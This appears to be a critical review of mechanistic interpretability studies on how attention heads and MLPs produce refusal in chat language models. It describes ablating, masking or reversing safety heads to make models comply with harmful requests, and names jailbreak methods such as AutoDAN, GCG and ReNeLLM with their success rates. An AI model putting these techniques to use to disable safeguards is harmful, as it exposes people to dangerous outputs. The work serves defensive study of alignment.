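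The table doesn't isolate the effect of the ablation method, because each method produced its own ranking of heads. In Llama-2, the two top-ten lists barely overlapped, so the table probably compares different heads as well as different interventions. Another experiment on Llama-2 comes closer to a direct comparison, since Zhou and colleagues describe ablating "the safety head" in both ways. Across three sets of harmful requests, the model complied with 59 to 67% under uniform attention, but only 5 to 7% with the head's output scaled down. They also forced the model to begin its answers agreeably, to see whether it would correct itself partway through. The intact model then complied with 35 to 47% of the requests, compared with 68 to 76% under uniform attention and 40 to 51% with the output scaled down.

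In Vicuna, scaling down worked slightly better than uniform attention on one set of requests and much worse on the other. So whatever explains the extreme contrast in Llama-2 may not apply to other models, even one with the same base.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced all the attention weights in the chat model with those of the pretrained base model and left everything else unchanged. The combined model refused nearly as well as the original chat model, so at least for this model, the changes post-training made to attention were not essential for refusal. They infer that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining, which seems reasonable. But pretraining doesn't teach a model to refuse reliably, so heads that work nearly as well with their pretrained weights are probably general-purpose heads that refusal relies on.

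Zhou and colleagues used five standard tests of reading, inference, common sense and science to see whether ablation harms the model more broadly. Ablating the safety heads with uniform attention lowered the scores only slightly, and typically by less than two methods of pruning the model's weights did. The model was therefore not generally broken, but these tests only require it to choose between given answers, so they don't measure how well it follows instructions. It may not follow them well. When given a long system prompt demanding harmless behaviour, followed by a harmful request, the ablated model neither refused nor answered but repeated part of the system prompt.

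These results suggest that refusal in Llama-2 is very sensitive to making attention uniform in a few heads. They don't establish that those heads specialise in safety, or that refusal normally depends on something they supply.

### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

Instead of ablating every head to rank them, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, measured how strongly each one writes along the refusal direction $r$. If $o_h$ is the head's output at the last token of a harmful request, its score is

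$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\|r\|}$$

Because of the absolute value in the numerator, a head that writes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that writes equally strongly for it. The top of the list may therefore include heads with opposite effects.

For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers ranked the heads, masked the outputs of the highest-ranked ones and used a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether the resulting answer was harmful. They tested Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen2, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Masking even a moderate number of heads substantially increased the share of harmful answers.

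The heads involved are a small minority, but more than just a few. In the examples that Huang and colleagues print, they masked between 20 and 50 heads to get a harmful answer, and 50 is about 5% of the heads in Llama-3. Masking many more damaged the models. At around 200 heads, answers became very short or incoherent. The share of Qwen's answers containing an apology and a claim not to understand the user rose from 4% with 100 heads masked to 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A judge that checks only for harmful content would rate these answers as safe, although the model had hardly recovered its ability to recognise harm.

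The paper doesn't describe a comparison with randomly chosen heads, so it's unclear how much removing any 50 heads would reduce refusal. General damage to the models probably doesn't fully explain the drop in refusal, since they could still write fluent answers to the harmful requests.

In Llama-2, four heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked near the top for every request. Huang and colleagues calculated the combined score of the top eight heads for requests rewritten by several automated jailbreak methods, which search for wordings that get a model to comply. The combined score was lower than for the original requests, although one method raised the score of a single head. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit the concentration of safety in a few heads. The measurements don't fully establish this, because the scores would also fall if a jailbreak caused earlier layers to process the request as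 harmless, leaving these heads with nothing to pass on.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

If refusal relies on only a few heads, one remedy is to train the model to refuse without them. Huang and colleagues did this with attention head dropout. At every training step on harmful requests, the method silences each head with probability 0.5 and doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the expected total the same. Because a different set of heads may be silenced each time, the model can't depend on any particular few.

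The training data contained 256 harmful instructions and a set of ordinary ones, all paired with the model's own original responses. The researchers applied dropout only to the harmful instructions and minimised a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{half the heads dropped}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{ordinary}}^{\text{all heads active}}$$

The loss on ordinary instructions was meant to keep the model's behaviour on them unchanged. The next table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful under four jailbreak methods, before and after training.

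| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models achieved this without refusing everything. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 79.1% to 81.1% for Llama-2 and fell slightly for the other three. Scores on general tests changed little overall. One of the larger losses was on ARC, a set of science questions, where Llama-2's score fell from 44.2 to 41.7.

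When Huang and colleagues masked high-ranking heads in the trained models, harmful answers increased much more gradually than before. They see this as evidence that safety now depends on more heads, which may well be true. But the training had already exposed the models to harmful requests with half their heads missing, so one would expect them to tolerate missing heads better. The projection may also be worse at identifying the important heads in the new models, even though the researchers recalculated the refusal direction for each one.

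The experiment shows that the full training procedure works well against these four jailbreak methods, but not how much of the improvement comes from spreading refusal over more heads. The paper compares the trained models with the originals, but not with models given the same extra safety training without dropout, so some of the gain may come from the 10 passes over 256 harmful instructions. Huang and colleagues mention that lower dropout rates could cause overfitting and make the models noticeably less useful, which suggests that the rate matters, but they give no jailbreak results for models trained at those rates.

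### Reversing a group of heads

In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) developed a method to look for heads associated with any concept, including safety. They represent the concept as a vector $v$, which for safety they obtain in much the same way as the refusal direction. They then calculate the cosine similarity between $v$ and each head's output, average it over the harmful requests, and select the highest-scoring heads as a "module".

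Cosine similarity does not depend on how much a head writes. Suppose the concept vector points along the first of two axes. A head that writes (3, 4) has a projection of 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, while a head that writes (0.1, 0) has a projection of 0.1 and a cosine similarity of 1. Huang and colleagues would rank the first head higher, while Su and colleagues would favor the second, which contributes almost nothing. Su and colleagues' score keeps its sign, so heads that write against the concept rank at the bottom.

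Su and colleagues selected ten safety-related heads in each of three chat models (Llama-2 7B, Qwen 7B and Gemma 7B). They chose the number by looking for a gap in the sorted scores between the top heads and the rest. In Llama-2, most of the ten were between layers 11 and 18.

To test a module, they multiplied the output of all its heads by a single number $s$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{h \notin \text{module}} \text{head}_h + s \sum_{h \in \text{module}} \text{head}_h + \text{MLP}$$

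Setting $s = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, $s = 0$ removes the heads' output, and a negative $s$ reverses its direction. In the safety experiments, Su and colleagues used negative values, chosen for each model after trying several.

They measured harmful compliance on HarmBench, using each model's default system prompt if it had one. Their comparison includes a version of each model whose weights were edited with Arditi and colleagues' method to remove the refusal direction.

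| Model | Unmodified | Direction erased | Ten heads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 8.2% | 73.0% | 84.3% |

In Llama-2, reversing ten heads had a much larger effect than erasing the direction. The effect was moderately larger in Gemma and about the same in Qwen. These differences don't mean that the heads matter more than the direction, because reversing heads can also push the model further. Erasing the direction sets the residual stream's component along it to zero, whereas reversing heads that write along it can make that component negative.

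For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that refusal needs these heads. In the earlier illustration, the model refused above a total of 2, and six heads together wrote 3 while other components wrote 4. Silencing the heads left 4, which was enough for refusal, but reversing them would leave 4 − 3 = 1, which is too little. Su and colleagues report no safety result for $s = 0$, which would have tested whether refusal needs the heads. They acknowledge that they do not emphasise causality, and that a module may include heads that don't matter or leave out heads that do.

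When Su and colleagues amplified the safety module instead, Llama-2 responded to a harmful request with a string of fragments such as "saf", "cert" and "safety". They consider this possible evidence that they had isolated the right heads. But it may only show that the heads' combined output points towards the vectors for those tokens, so that extreme amplification makes them the model's top predictions.

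Their other examples show that reversing heads can have side effects. When they reversed a module for San Francisco in a small Gemma model and asked for five cities in California, the list included New York and London. They checked general abilities after amplifying a reasoning module and found no major losses, but report no similar check for the safety module. Some of the 71% compliance in Llama-2 could therefore come with wider changes in the model's behaviour.

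Su and colleagues compared modules for four concepts, each made up of five attention heads, in the base and chat versions of the same Gemma model. Only one of the twenty heads changed. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that pretraining largely determines what heads do, but only indirectly, because none of the four concepts was safety.

### Why the searches found different heads

In Llama-2 7B Chat, the four searches found heads at quite different depths. The layer numbers below may be off by one between studies because some researchers count from zero.

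| Search | How it selects heads | Where it finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and Obeso | Patching harmful outputs into harmless requests, at the closing tag's first bracket | Six heads in layers 5 to 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Effect of uniform attention | Strongest head in layer 2 |
| Huang and colleagues | Size of the output along the refusal direction, at the last token | Consistently high-ranking heads in layers 12 and 16 |
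| Su and colleagues | Cosine similarity to a safety vector | Ten heads, mostly in layers 11 to 18 |

Huang and colleagues note that their results differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, who found important heads mainly in early layers. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Ablating a head in layer 2 changes the input to nearly every later layer, so it can have a large effect even if the head's output contains no information about harm. Such a head would score low on similarity to the refusal direction, which researchers typically extract from later layers, after the model has combined the words of a request.

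Huang and colleagues agree with Su and colleagues about the middle layers, but the two searches are not independent. Both compare heads' outputs with a difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so they should tend to find heads in the same part of the model.

The results could also reflect different stages of one process. Early heads might help combine the words of the request, heads in layers 5 to 10 might write a signal of harm at the closing tag, and heads in the middle layers might carry that signal to the last token, where the answer begins. This would fit the locations in the table, but none of the four studies traced a signal from one group to another.

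## Do refusal heads work together as a circuit?

Heads at different depths could be stages of a single process, or each could affect refusal independently. A "circuit" is a set of components and the connections through which they influence one another. To show such a connection, researchers have to change one head and measure the effect on a later one. Two studies from 2026 did this and describe similar arrangements, in which heads in early or middle layers respond to objectionable content and later heads turn that response into a refusal.

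### A gate and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, the more detailed of the two, Frank tested the layer-17 head in Qwen3-8B described earlier. Frank, an independent researcher, is the preprint's sole author and has revised it several times, narrowing some of its claims.

The idea behind it comes from a companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026). Frank argues that safety evaluations mostly check whether a model represents a dangerous concept and whether it refuses, so they miss the step that connects the two, which he calls routing. For example, four models may all represent a question as politically sensitive, but one refuses it, one answers with propaganda, one gives the facts and one makes up an unrelated story.

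In Qwen3-8B, Frank places detection in layers 15 and 16. The detection signal depends on context, so it is weak for a tourist's question about Tiananmen Square and strong for a question about 1989. A "gate" head in layer 17 then writes to the residual stream, and several "amplifier" heads in layers 22 and 23 strengthen its output. The gate attends mainly to the sensitive word in sensitive questions and to punctuation in harmless ones. The amplifiers attend to formatting tokens in both cases.

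He used 24 pairs of questions to find these heads and 120 pairs to confirm them. A typical pair asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. Four tests support the proposed circuit.

The first step, direct logit attribution, would not have identified the gate. It ranked the gate 149th on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120. Heads in layers 28 to 35 contributed most to the output scores.

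In the second test, Frank took each candidate head's output along a direction associated with sensitive content and subtracted five times that amount. He then measured how much this raised the probability of the harmless question's answer after the sensitive question. An output of 2 becomes 2 − 10 = −8, so the intervention reverses the head's output along that direction and makes it four times as large. This can show that a head has influence, but it exaggerates how much the model normally relies on that head. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, 13 were in layers 22 and 23, and the gate ranked sixth.

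Frank then patched ten heads in both directions to separate the two roles. A head is a gate candidate if it is both necessary and sufficient, and an amplifier candidate if it is necessary but not noticeably sufficient. The layer-17 head had the strongest joint result, with the 1.13% necessity and 0.34% sufficiency given earlier. The leading amplifier candidate, head 7 in layer 22, had a necessity of about 0.8%.

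Low sufficiency is weak evidence that a head amplifies a signal. The labels are based on the idea that an amplifier has nothing to strengthen when the question is harmless. But the output saved from the sensitive run already contains the strengthened signal, so inserting it into the harmless run should have an effect.

The fourth test is the only one that links the gate to particular later heads. Frank set the gate's output to zero and recalculated the direct contributions of six heads in layers 22 and 23. Five contributions fell by 5 to 26%, and the sixth rose by about 10%. For two of the five, the confidence interval only just excluded zero. The average drop was larger than with random heads, so the connection is probably real. But the later heads kept roughly three quarters or more of their contributions with the gate silenced, so it seems to supply only part of what they respond to, rather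 than controlling all of it as the name "gate" suggests.

An earlier version of the paper cited the gate's drop in rank as further evidence of amplification. The gate had the second-largest contribution of any head when measured just after layer 17, but was outside the top 20 when measured at the output. Frank now points out that the gate's contribution stays the same while more heads enter the ranking, so the drop is not evidence of amplification.

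The political questions also make it hard to tell how much the Qwen result is about refusal. Without any intervention, the model refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions by an automated count, including all eight about Tiananmen Square. It answered most of the others, sometimes with a slant. Since a change of subject can also affect the patching score, some of the gate's 1.13% could reflect which event the question is about.

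### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Frank also prepared 120 pairs of safety prompts, which are closer to ordinary refusal. Most are based on HarmBench requests. In Phi-4-mini, the gate is a head in layer 13. It ranked first in both the directional test and the patching test, with a necessity of 3.4%. Zeroing it weakened three of five later heads by 6 to 16%, barely changed a fourth, and strengthened the fifth.

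In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a layer-13 head also ranked first in both tests. Its necessity was 8.4%, the highest of any model in the study. Zeroing it gave less clear results. Only three of the five comparison heads come after the gate, and two of those weakened while one strengthened.

The other two comparison heads in Gemma serve as an accidental control. They are in layers 8 and 12, so changes to layer 13 can't affect what they write at the end of the prompt. Yet the layer-12 head's measured contribution fell slightly when Frank zeroed the gate. He explains that removing a head can change how the whole residual stream is rescaled before the output, which affects every head's calculated share. His earlier count of three suppressed heads in Gemma seems to have included this one. Rescaling may also account for some of the weakening in the other models, but it can't easily explain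 why one head's contribution in Qwen3-8B fell 26% while another's rose 10%.

The evidence from nine further models is weaker. An earlier abstract by Frank, on the ICML website, presents them as showing the same pattern, for a total of twelve models from six laboratories. The current version describes the work on these nine as screening for candidate heads. Frank ran the directional and patching tests on them, but did not zero the candidate heads to see whether later heads weakened, and did not check whether the models' answers changed.

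The head selected for each model was the tested head with the largest sum of necessity and sufficiency scores. This rule always selects a head, even if none is a gate, and it doesn't require both scores to be positive. In seven of the nine models, the selected head was not the one with the largest directional effect. In three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B), the selected head is in the last layer. It may affect the answer, but it can't start a circuit like the one proposed for Qwen3-8B, because there are no later heads for it to influence.

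The choice of head can also depend on the sample. In one Llama model, the selected head was in layer 13 when Frank used 16 pairs and in layer 27 when he used 120. In Llama-3.3-70B, a different method of choosing candidates identified a head with higher necessity than the head originally selected, but the new head's average sufficiency was slightly negative.

Four of the model families include a smaller and a larger model, so their results can be compared across sizes. The directional effect in the table is the increase in the log-probability of each token of the harmless answer. An effect of 1 makes each token about 2.7 times as likely on average, and an effect of 0.016 makes it about 1.6% more likely.

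| Family and sizes | Largest directional effect | Necessity of patching candidate | Depth of patching candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B → 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% | 50% → 90% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B → 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% | 33% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% | 89% → 99% |
| Qwen3, 8B → 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% | 47% → 88% |

The directional effect of the strongest head was smaller in every larger model, and in Qwen2.5 it almost disappeared. The necessity scores fell in three families and rose in Qwen3. Frank takes this to mean that larger models spread routing over more heads. That is plausible, but the number of heads alone wouldn't explain the smaller effect. Qwen2.5-72B has about six and a half times as many heads as the 7B model, while its largest effect is more than fifty times smaller. The screen may also be worse at finding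 the important heads in a large model. The last column gives some reason to suspect this. In every family, the heads selected in the larger model are closer to the end of the network, where one would expect to find heads that express a decision already made.

### A circuit found from the other end

The second study covers six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, compare requests that differ by a single word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a model from everyday items. They look for "detection heads", whose attention from the last token to that word rises when the word is harmful. If $a_h(w)$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to the word $w$ from the last token, the score for one pair is

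$$D_h = a_h(\text{"bomb"}) - a_h(\text{"model"})$$

and they average it over many pairs. Their "refusal heads" are those that write most strongly along a refusal direction while the model is generating its answer. Between the two they place individual MLP units that write along the same direction.

To test the connection, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two requests and measured the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction. In five models, putting the neutral outputs into the harmful run closed 20 to 35% of the gap in that contribution between the two runs, and the reverse swap closed 39 to 71%. Llama-3 8B was the exception, at 0.7% and 18%. One of the five was Llama-2 7B Chat, which all the earlier searches had included. Its figures of 30% and 66% are the most direct evidence so far that early and late heads in that model are connected.

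These figures aren't comparable to Frank's much smaller 1.13%. Chu and colleagues swapped a group of heads and measured the effect on later heads, whereas Frank swapped one head and measured the effect on the probability of an answer.

As Chu and colleagues argue, the swap rules out that detection heads and refusal heads merely respond to a common cause, but it doesn't show that the detection heads are specialised for harm. They were selected for attending to the one word that differs, so they may simply pass later layers the object of the request, whether a bomb or a model. General-purpose heads that carry the object of a sentence could produce the same result. Swapping outputs between two harmless requests, such as one for a model and one for a cake, would show how much the refusal heads respond to any change of object.

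Chu and colleagues also zeroed growing numbers of detection heads. The refusal heads' contribution fell steeply, while zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. Chu and colleagues call this definitive proof that the detection heads drive refusal. But they again measured the activity of later heads, and a model could keep refusing after that activity dropped.

### Do the answers change?

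Both studies also generated answers, and these support the circuits less clearly than the internal measures do.

The detection signal affects what Qwen3-8B says. As Frank subtracted more of it from the residual stream, the model went from refusing all eight Tiananmen questions to refusing none, according to machine labels. But this result is evidence only about the input to the proposed circuit, because the signal could affect the answer through other later components, including the MLPs, without passing through the gate.

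Frank tested the heads directly in Phi-4-mini, generating answers to 120 prompts without intervention and under each of five interventions. People then labelled 33 answers from each condition without knowing which condition had produced them. The model refused in all 33 without intervention, and in 32 when he ablated the gate, as described earlier. When he intervened on ten heads in several layers, it refused in 8. Intervening on a group of 26 heads had a smaller effect, with 14 refusals, possibly because some of the extra heads normally work against refusal.

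The ten-head intervention produced a large change. Of the 15 prompts that people had labelled both with and without it, 11 went from refusal to non-refusal and none went the other way. However, Frank did not test ten random heads, so part of the drop in refusals may come from disturbing that many heads. The labels also record only whether the model refused, so a nonsensical answer would count the same as a harmful one. He chose this sample of answers after labelling had begun, though not based on their content, and he treats the test as post hoc.

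Of the twelve models, Gemma-2-2B had the gate with the highest necessity score. Yet intervening on all the identified groups of heads in that model reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, according to an automatic classifier. A head can evidently account for a large share of an internal gap without refusal depending on it.

Frank used 96 human-labelled answers from Phi-4-mini to test whether refusal correlated with how far an intervention moved the residual stream along a direction for sensitive content. The overall correlation was 0.43, mostly because some interventions had larger effects than others on both measures. Among answers from the same intervention, the correlation was −0.09, with a wide interval that included zero. This within-intervention result rests on limited data, since three of the interventions produced almost no variation in refusal. He concludes that the internal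 measure can't replace reading the answer to a particular prompt.

Chu and colleagues tested how strengthening their circuit affected the models' behaviour. They doubled the output of the top detection and refusal heads and, in some models, also amplified the MLP units. They then attacked the edited models with GCG, an automated jailbreak method. On average, a classifier labelled about 70% of the edited models' answers as safe, compared with 43% for the original models.

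This shows that the components can push a model towards refusal, as the six Llama-2 heads did when Arditi and Obeso doubled their outputs. It is weaker evidence about whether the model needs them. In five of the six models, the edit also increased refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Mistral-7B, these rose from 32% to 48%. Chu and colleagues describe such changes as marginal, but that seems too generous for Mistral-7B. Part of the added safety probably comes from the models refusing more in general.

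### One set of heads for different refusals?

The circuits above concern requests that a model refuses because of their content. A model should also refuse when it cannot know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

The researchers built 213 sets of four similar questions. In one set, for example, one question might ask for a fictional character's phone number, which doesn't exist, and another for the number of a resident in the user's building, which is private. The other two are close rewordings of these that the model should answer. The researchers tested Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, plus a version of each that they had fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so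 the results concern clear cases.

Son and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each kind of refusal in the usual way, by taking the difference between average activations. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The values were similar in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

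The researchers also split each direction into a shared part, along the line midway between the two, and a remainder specific to that kind of refusal. At the same layer, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers sound like additional evidence, but they follow from the cosine similarity $c$ by geometry:

$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

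With $c = 0.70$, for instance, the two lengths are 0.92 and 0.39.

The overlap is asymmetrical. A simple classifier trained to separate unsafe questions from their answerable versions was also 80 to 86% accurate on unanswerable questions. A classifier trained on unanswerable questions was only 58 to 63% accurate on unsafe ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this difference arises because unanswerable questions are easier to classify. In the original Llama model, a classifier trained and tested on them was 95% accurate, compared with 82% for unsafe questions. Training on the other type of question instead lowered accuracy by about 10 points on unanswerable questions and 23 points on unsafe ones, so a smaller asymmetry remains.

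Son and colleagues interpret the overlap as a two-step process in which the model first determines that it will refuse and later determines the reason. Adding either direction to the residual stream generally made the models refuse answerable questions more often, with a strong effect in the fine-tuned Llama and a weak one in the fine-tuned Gemma. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that adding the direction for any of eleven kinds of refusal had nearly the same effect.

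To find heads behind the shared direction, the researchers scored every head in the three fine-tuned models by how much it writes along that direction. Most heads wrote very little along either refusal direction. Those that wrote more tended to do so for both kinds of refusal, and a smaller number wrote mainly for one. Ablating the top five shared heads in each model reduced the residual stream's component along the shared direction more than ablating random heads did. Patching the same heads' outputs from refused questions into answerable ones increased that component more than patching random heads did.

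The comparison with random heads is not a very demanding test, because Son and colleagues chose the five heads that contribute most to this component. Removing them should reduce it more than removing five random heads, unless later parts of the model make up for the loss. The experiment measured only the component, not whether the models still refused. The researchers say these results don't establish a complete causal circuit for the shared direction.

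The heads' positions also make them unlikely to be where the shared signal begins. In the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, they are in the last fifth of the network, while the two refusal directions are most similar between a quarter and halfway through. Heads that late could be strengthening or expressing a decision that earlier components have made, somewhat like Frank's amplifiers. In Gemma, however, the top heads are spread over the early and middle layers. The head experiments used only models fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal, so that training could also partly explain why the heads are shared, although the two directions already overlapped in the original models.

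## How much of refusal lies outside the attention heads?

Most searches for refusal heads don't test the MLPs, although MLPs also write to the residual stream and could turn a signal from the heads into the words of a refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) propose that attention makes harmful requests distinguishable from harmless ones, and that MLPs in late layers then push the model towards refusing. They compared the combined output of all the heads in each layer with the output of that layer's MLP, but didn't examine single heads.

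### Measuring recognition and refusal separately

Weng and colleagues measured recognition with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. For each layer, they trained one probe on the attention output and another on the MLP output. They used 70 pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests for training and 30 other pairs for testing. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

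To measure refusal, they read the residual stream partway through the model as if it were the final state. The model's last normalisation and output matrix turn the stream $x$ into a score $z$ for every token. They then compare eight refusing tokens $R$, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight complying tokens $C$, such as "Sure" and "Here":

$$\text{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

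This refusal evidence score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities. A component's refusal writing score is how much the refusal evidence changes when the model adds that component's output to the stream. The gap that Weng and colleagues report is the average writing score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

Here is an invented example for one layer. The complying tokens have a total probability of 0.08 throughout.

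| Point in the layer | Refusing tokens, harmful request | Evidence | Refusing tokens, harmless request | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 0.02 | −1.4 | 0.01 | −2.1 |
| After attention | 0.04 | −0.7 | 0.02 | −1.4 |
| After the MLP | 0.32 | 1.4 | 0.04 | −0.7 |

Attention adds 0.7 for both requests, so its gap is zero. The MLP adds 2.1 for the harmful request and 0.7 for the harmless one, a gap of 1.4.

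### What changes after pretraining

Weng and colleagues compared 18 pretrained base models with the chat models made from them. The models come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 36 models, attention outputs had a higher average probe score than MLP outputs, and the difference was largest in early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream made harmful requests easier to separate from harmless ones, but adding the MLP output made almost no difference.

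This half of the result follows partly from how transformers work. In the chat models, the measurement is at a template token that is the same for every request, so only attention can bring information that differs between requests to that token.

Probe scores didn't systematically rise after post-training, so harmfulness was already readable in the base models. But a probe can succeed by using words or topics that are more common in harmful requests, so this doesn't show that a base model represents harm as such.

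Refusal writing did change. The MLPs' gap, summed over all layers, rose in all 18 pairs, while attention's rose in 12. The MLP total was higher than the attention total in every chat model. The next table summarises three other measures across the pairs.

| Measure | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing against refusal, relative to writing for it: MLPs | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Writing against refusal, relative to writing for it: attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
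| Preference for refusal over random vocabularies: MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Preference for refusal over random vocabularies: attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

In the first two rows, a value above 1 means there is more writing against refusal than for it. This is still true of attention in the chat models, so a low attention total can hide large contributions that cancel. The next two rows compare positive writing for the refusal vocabulary with the median for 16 random vocabularies of the same size. MLPs in the chat models write about four times as much for the refusal vocabulary as for the median random one, so they aren't just writing more for all words.

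The researchers also tracked six Qwen models that can reason before they answer. During the reasoning, probes could still detect harmfulness, but MLP refusal writing stayed weak at the three points they sampled. It then rose to a median of 16.8 just before the first token of the visible answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that point was 13.9 for MLPs and −1.5 for attention.

The timing is less surprising given that the measure uses words that typically open an answer. "Sorry" would be an unlikely next word in the middle of a model's reasoning, even if the reasoning had already led to a refusal. If the model represents that outcome in some other form, this score would not detect it.

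### Restoring the MLPs' outputs

To test whether the two stages are connected, Weng and colleagues changed attention and then undid the MLPs' response. For a harmless request, the test works like this:

1. Run the model normally and record its refusal evidence and its MLP outputs.
2. Run it again, replacing the attention output in a few layers with the output from a matched harmful request.
3. Repeat step 2, but set the MLP outputs in selected later layers back to their values from step 1.

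Suppose refusal evidence is −5 in the first run, −1 in the second, which adds the attention patch, and −4 in the third, which keeps the patch but restores the MLPs. The patch would have raised the evidence by 4, and restoring the MLPs would have removed 3 of that, or 75%. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, inserting attention outputs from harmless requests into runs on harmful ones.

As a control, they restored the attention outputs in the same later layers instead. They chose the layers using 50 pairs of requests and measured the effects on 50 others, with reasoning off.

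| Model | Effect removed by restoring MLPs | Effect removed by restoring attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

Negative values mean that restoring attention increased the patch's effect. The comparison somewhat favours the MLPs, because the researchers chose these layers because their MLPs write refusal. Layers where attention writes strongly might have given a different result. In a larger test on 100 pairs, restoring MLPs in Qwen3.5-9B removed only 11 to 19% of the effect, so the pathway doesn't account for the effect equally well in every model.

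The choice of MLP layers also matters less than one might expect. In the three models from the table, restoring the selected MLPs removed 64 to 87% of the effect on the full 100 pairs, compared with 30 to 84% for a random set of later MLPs. The researchers drew only one random set per model, and it could overlap with the selected layers.

They also generated full answers and had a language model judge them. Gemma-4 12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests normally, 58 after the attention patch and 16 once they restored the MLPs. For Qwen3-8B, the numbers were 11, 39 and 14. With reasoning on, the attention patch barely changed refusals in either model, so restoring the MLPs had little to reverse.

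The Gemma result makes it hard to assign refusal to one kind of component. Changing only the attention outputs in a few layers made the model refuse many harmless requests, but this effect depended on later MLPs. When components work in series like this, each can be necessary for most of the effect, so their shares need not add up to 100%.

Weng and colleagues turned their measures into a diagnostic called Sentinel, which gives each request a perception score, based on probes of selected attention layers, and a decision score, based on refusal writing by selected MLPs. One jailbreak method, ReNeLLM, disguises harmful requests as harmless tasks such as completing code. Its prompts scored low on perception and fairly low on decision. Prompts from two other methods scored higher on perception than ReNeLLM's but still produced weak refusal writing. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused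 had higher perception scores than harmless requests the models answered, and usually higher decision scores too.

Sentinel also uses layer-by-layer versions of these scores to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both before the model answers. The researchers tested it in eight models, mainly on jailbreaks that had previously worked and harmless requests the models had previously refused. With no reminder, the models complied with 96% of the jailbreaks and refused 89% of those harmless requests. Sentinel lowered these rates to 35% and 56%. Always adding the safety reminder instead lowered jailbreak compliance to 30% but left refusals of the harmless requests at 85%.

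### Does the refusal score favour late layers?

Reading an intermediate state through the output vocabulary, a method known as the logit lens, assumes that the state is already in a form the output matrix can decode. But earlier layers may represent refusal along a direction that doesn't yet favour words such as "Sorry". If a late MLP converts that direction into words, the method attributes the refusal to the MLP, and a middle-layer head that wrote the original signal could score close to zero.

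The random vocabularies address the separate possibility that late MLPs write strongly towards any set of tokens. The researchers also tried three other refusal vocabularies in each of three models, which made 12 combinations of model and vocabulary with the original included. MLP writing was higher in the chat model than in the base model in all 12, and higher than attention writing in 11. The exception was Qwen3-8B with one of the new vocabularies, where the totals were 7.2 for MLPs and 7.7 for attention. But these vocabularies all consist of words found near the start of answers, so they share any bias towards layers that produce those words.

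In the main comparison, chat models received the request in their chat format while base models did not. As another control, the researchers gave six pairs of models identical plain text. MLP refusal writing was still higher in all six chat models. But the share of that writing in the last quarter of layers rose from base to chat model in only two pairs, and in Llama-3.1 8B it fell from 25% to 23%. The increase in writing therefore looks robust, though the shift towards late layers seems to depend partly on the chat format.

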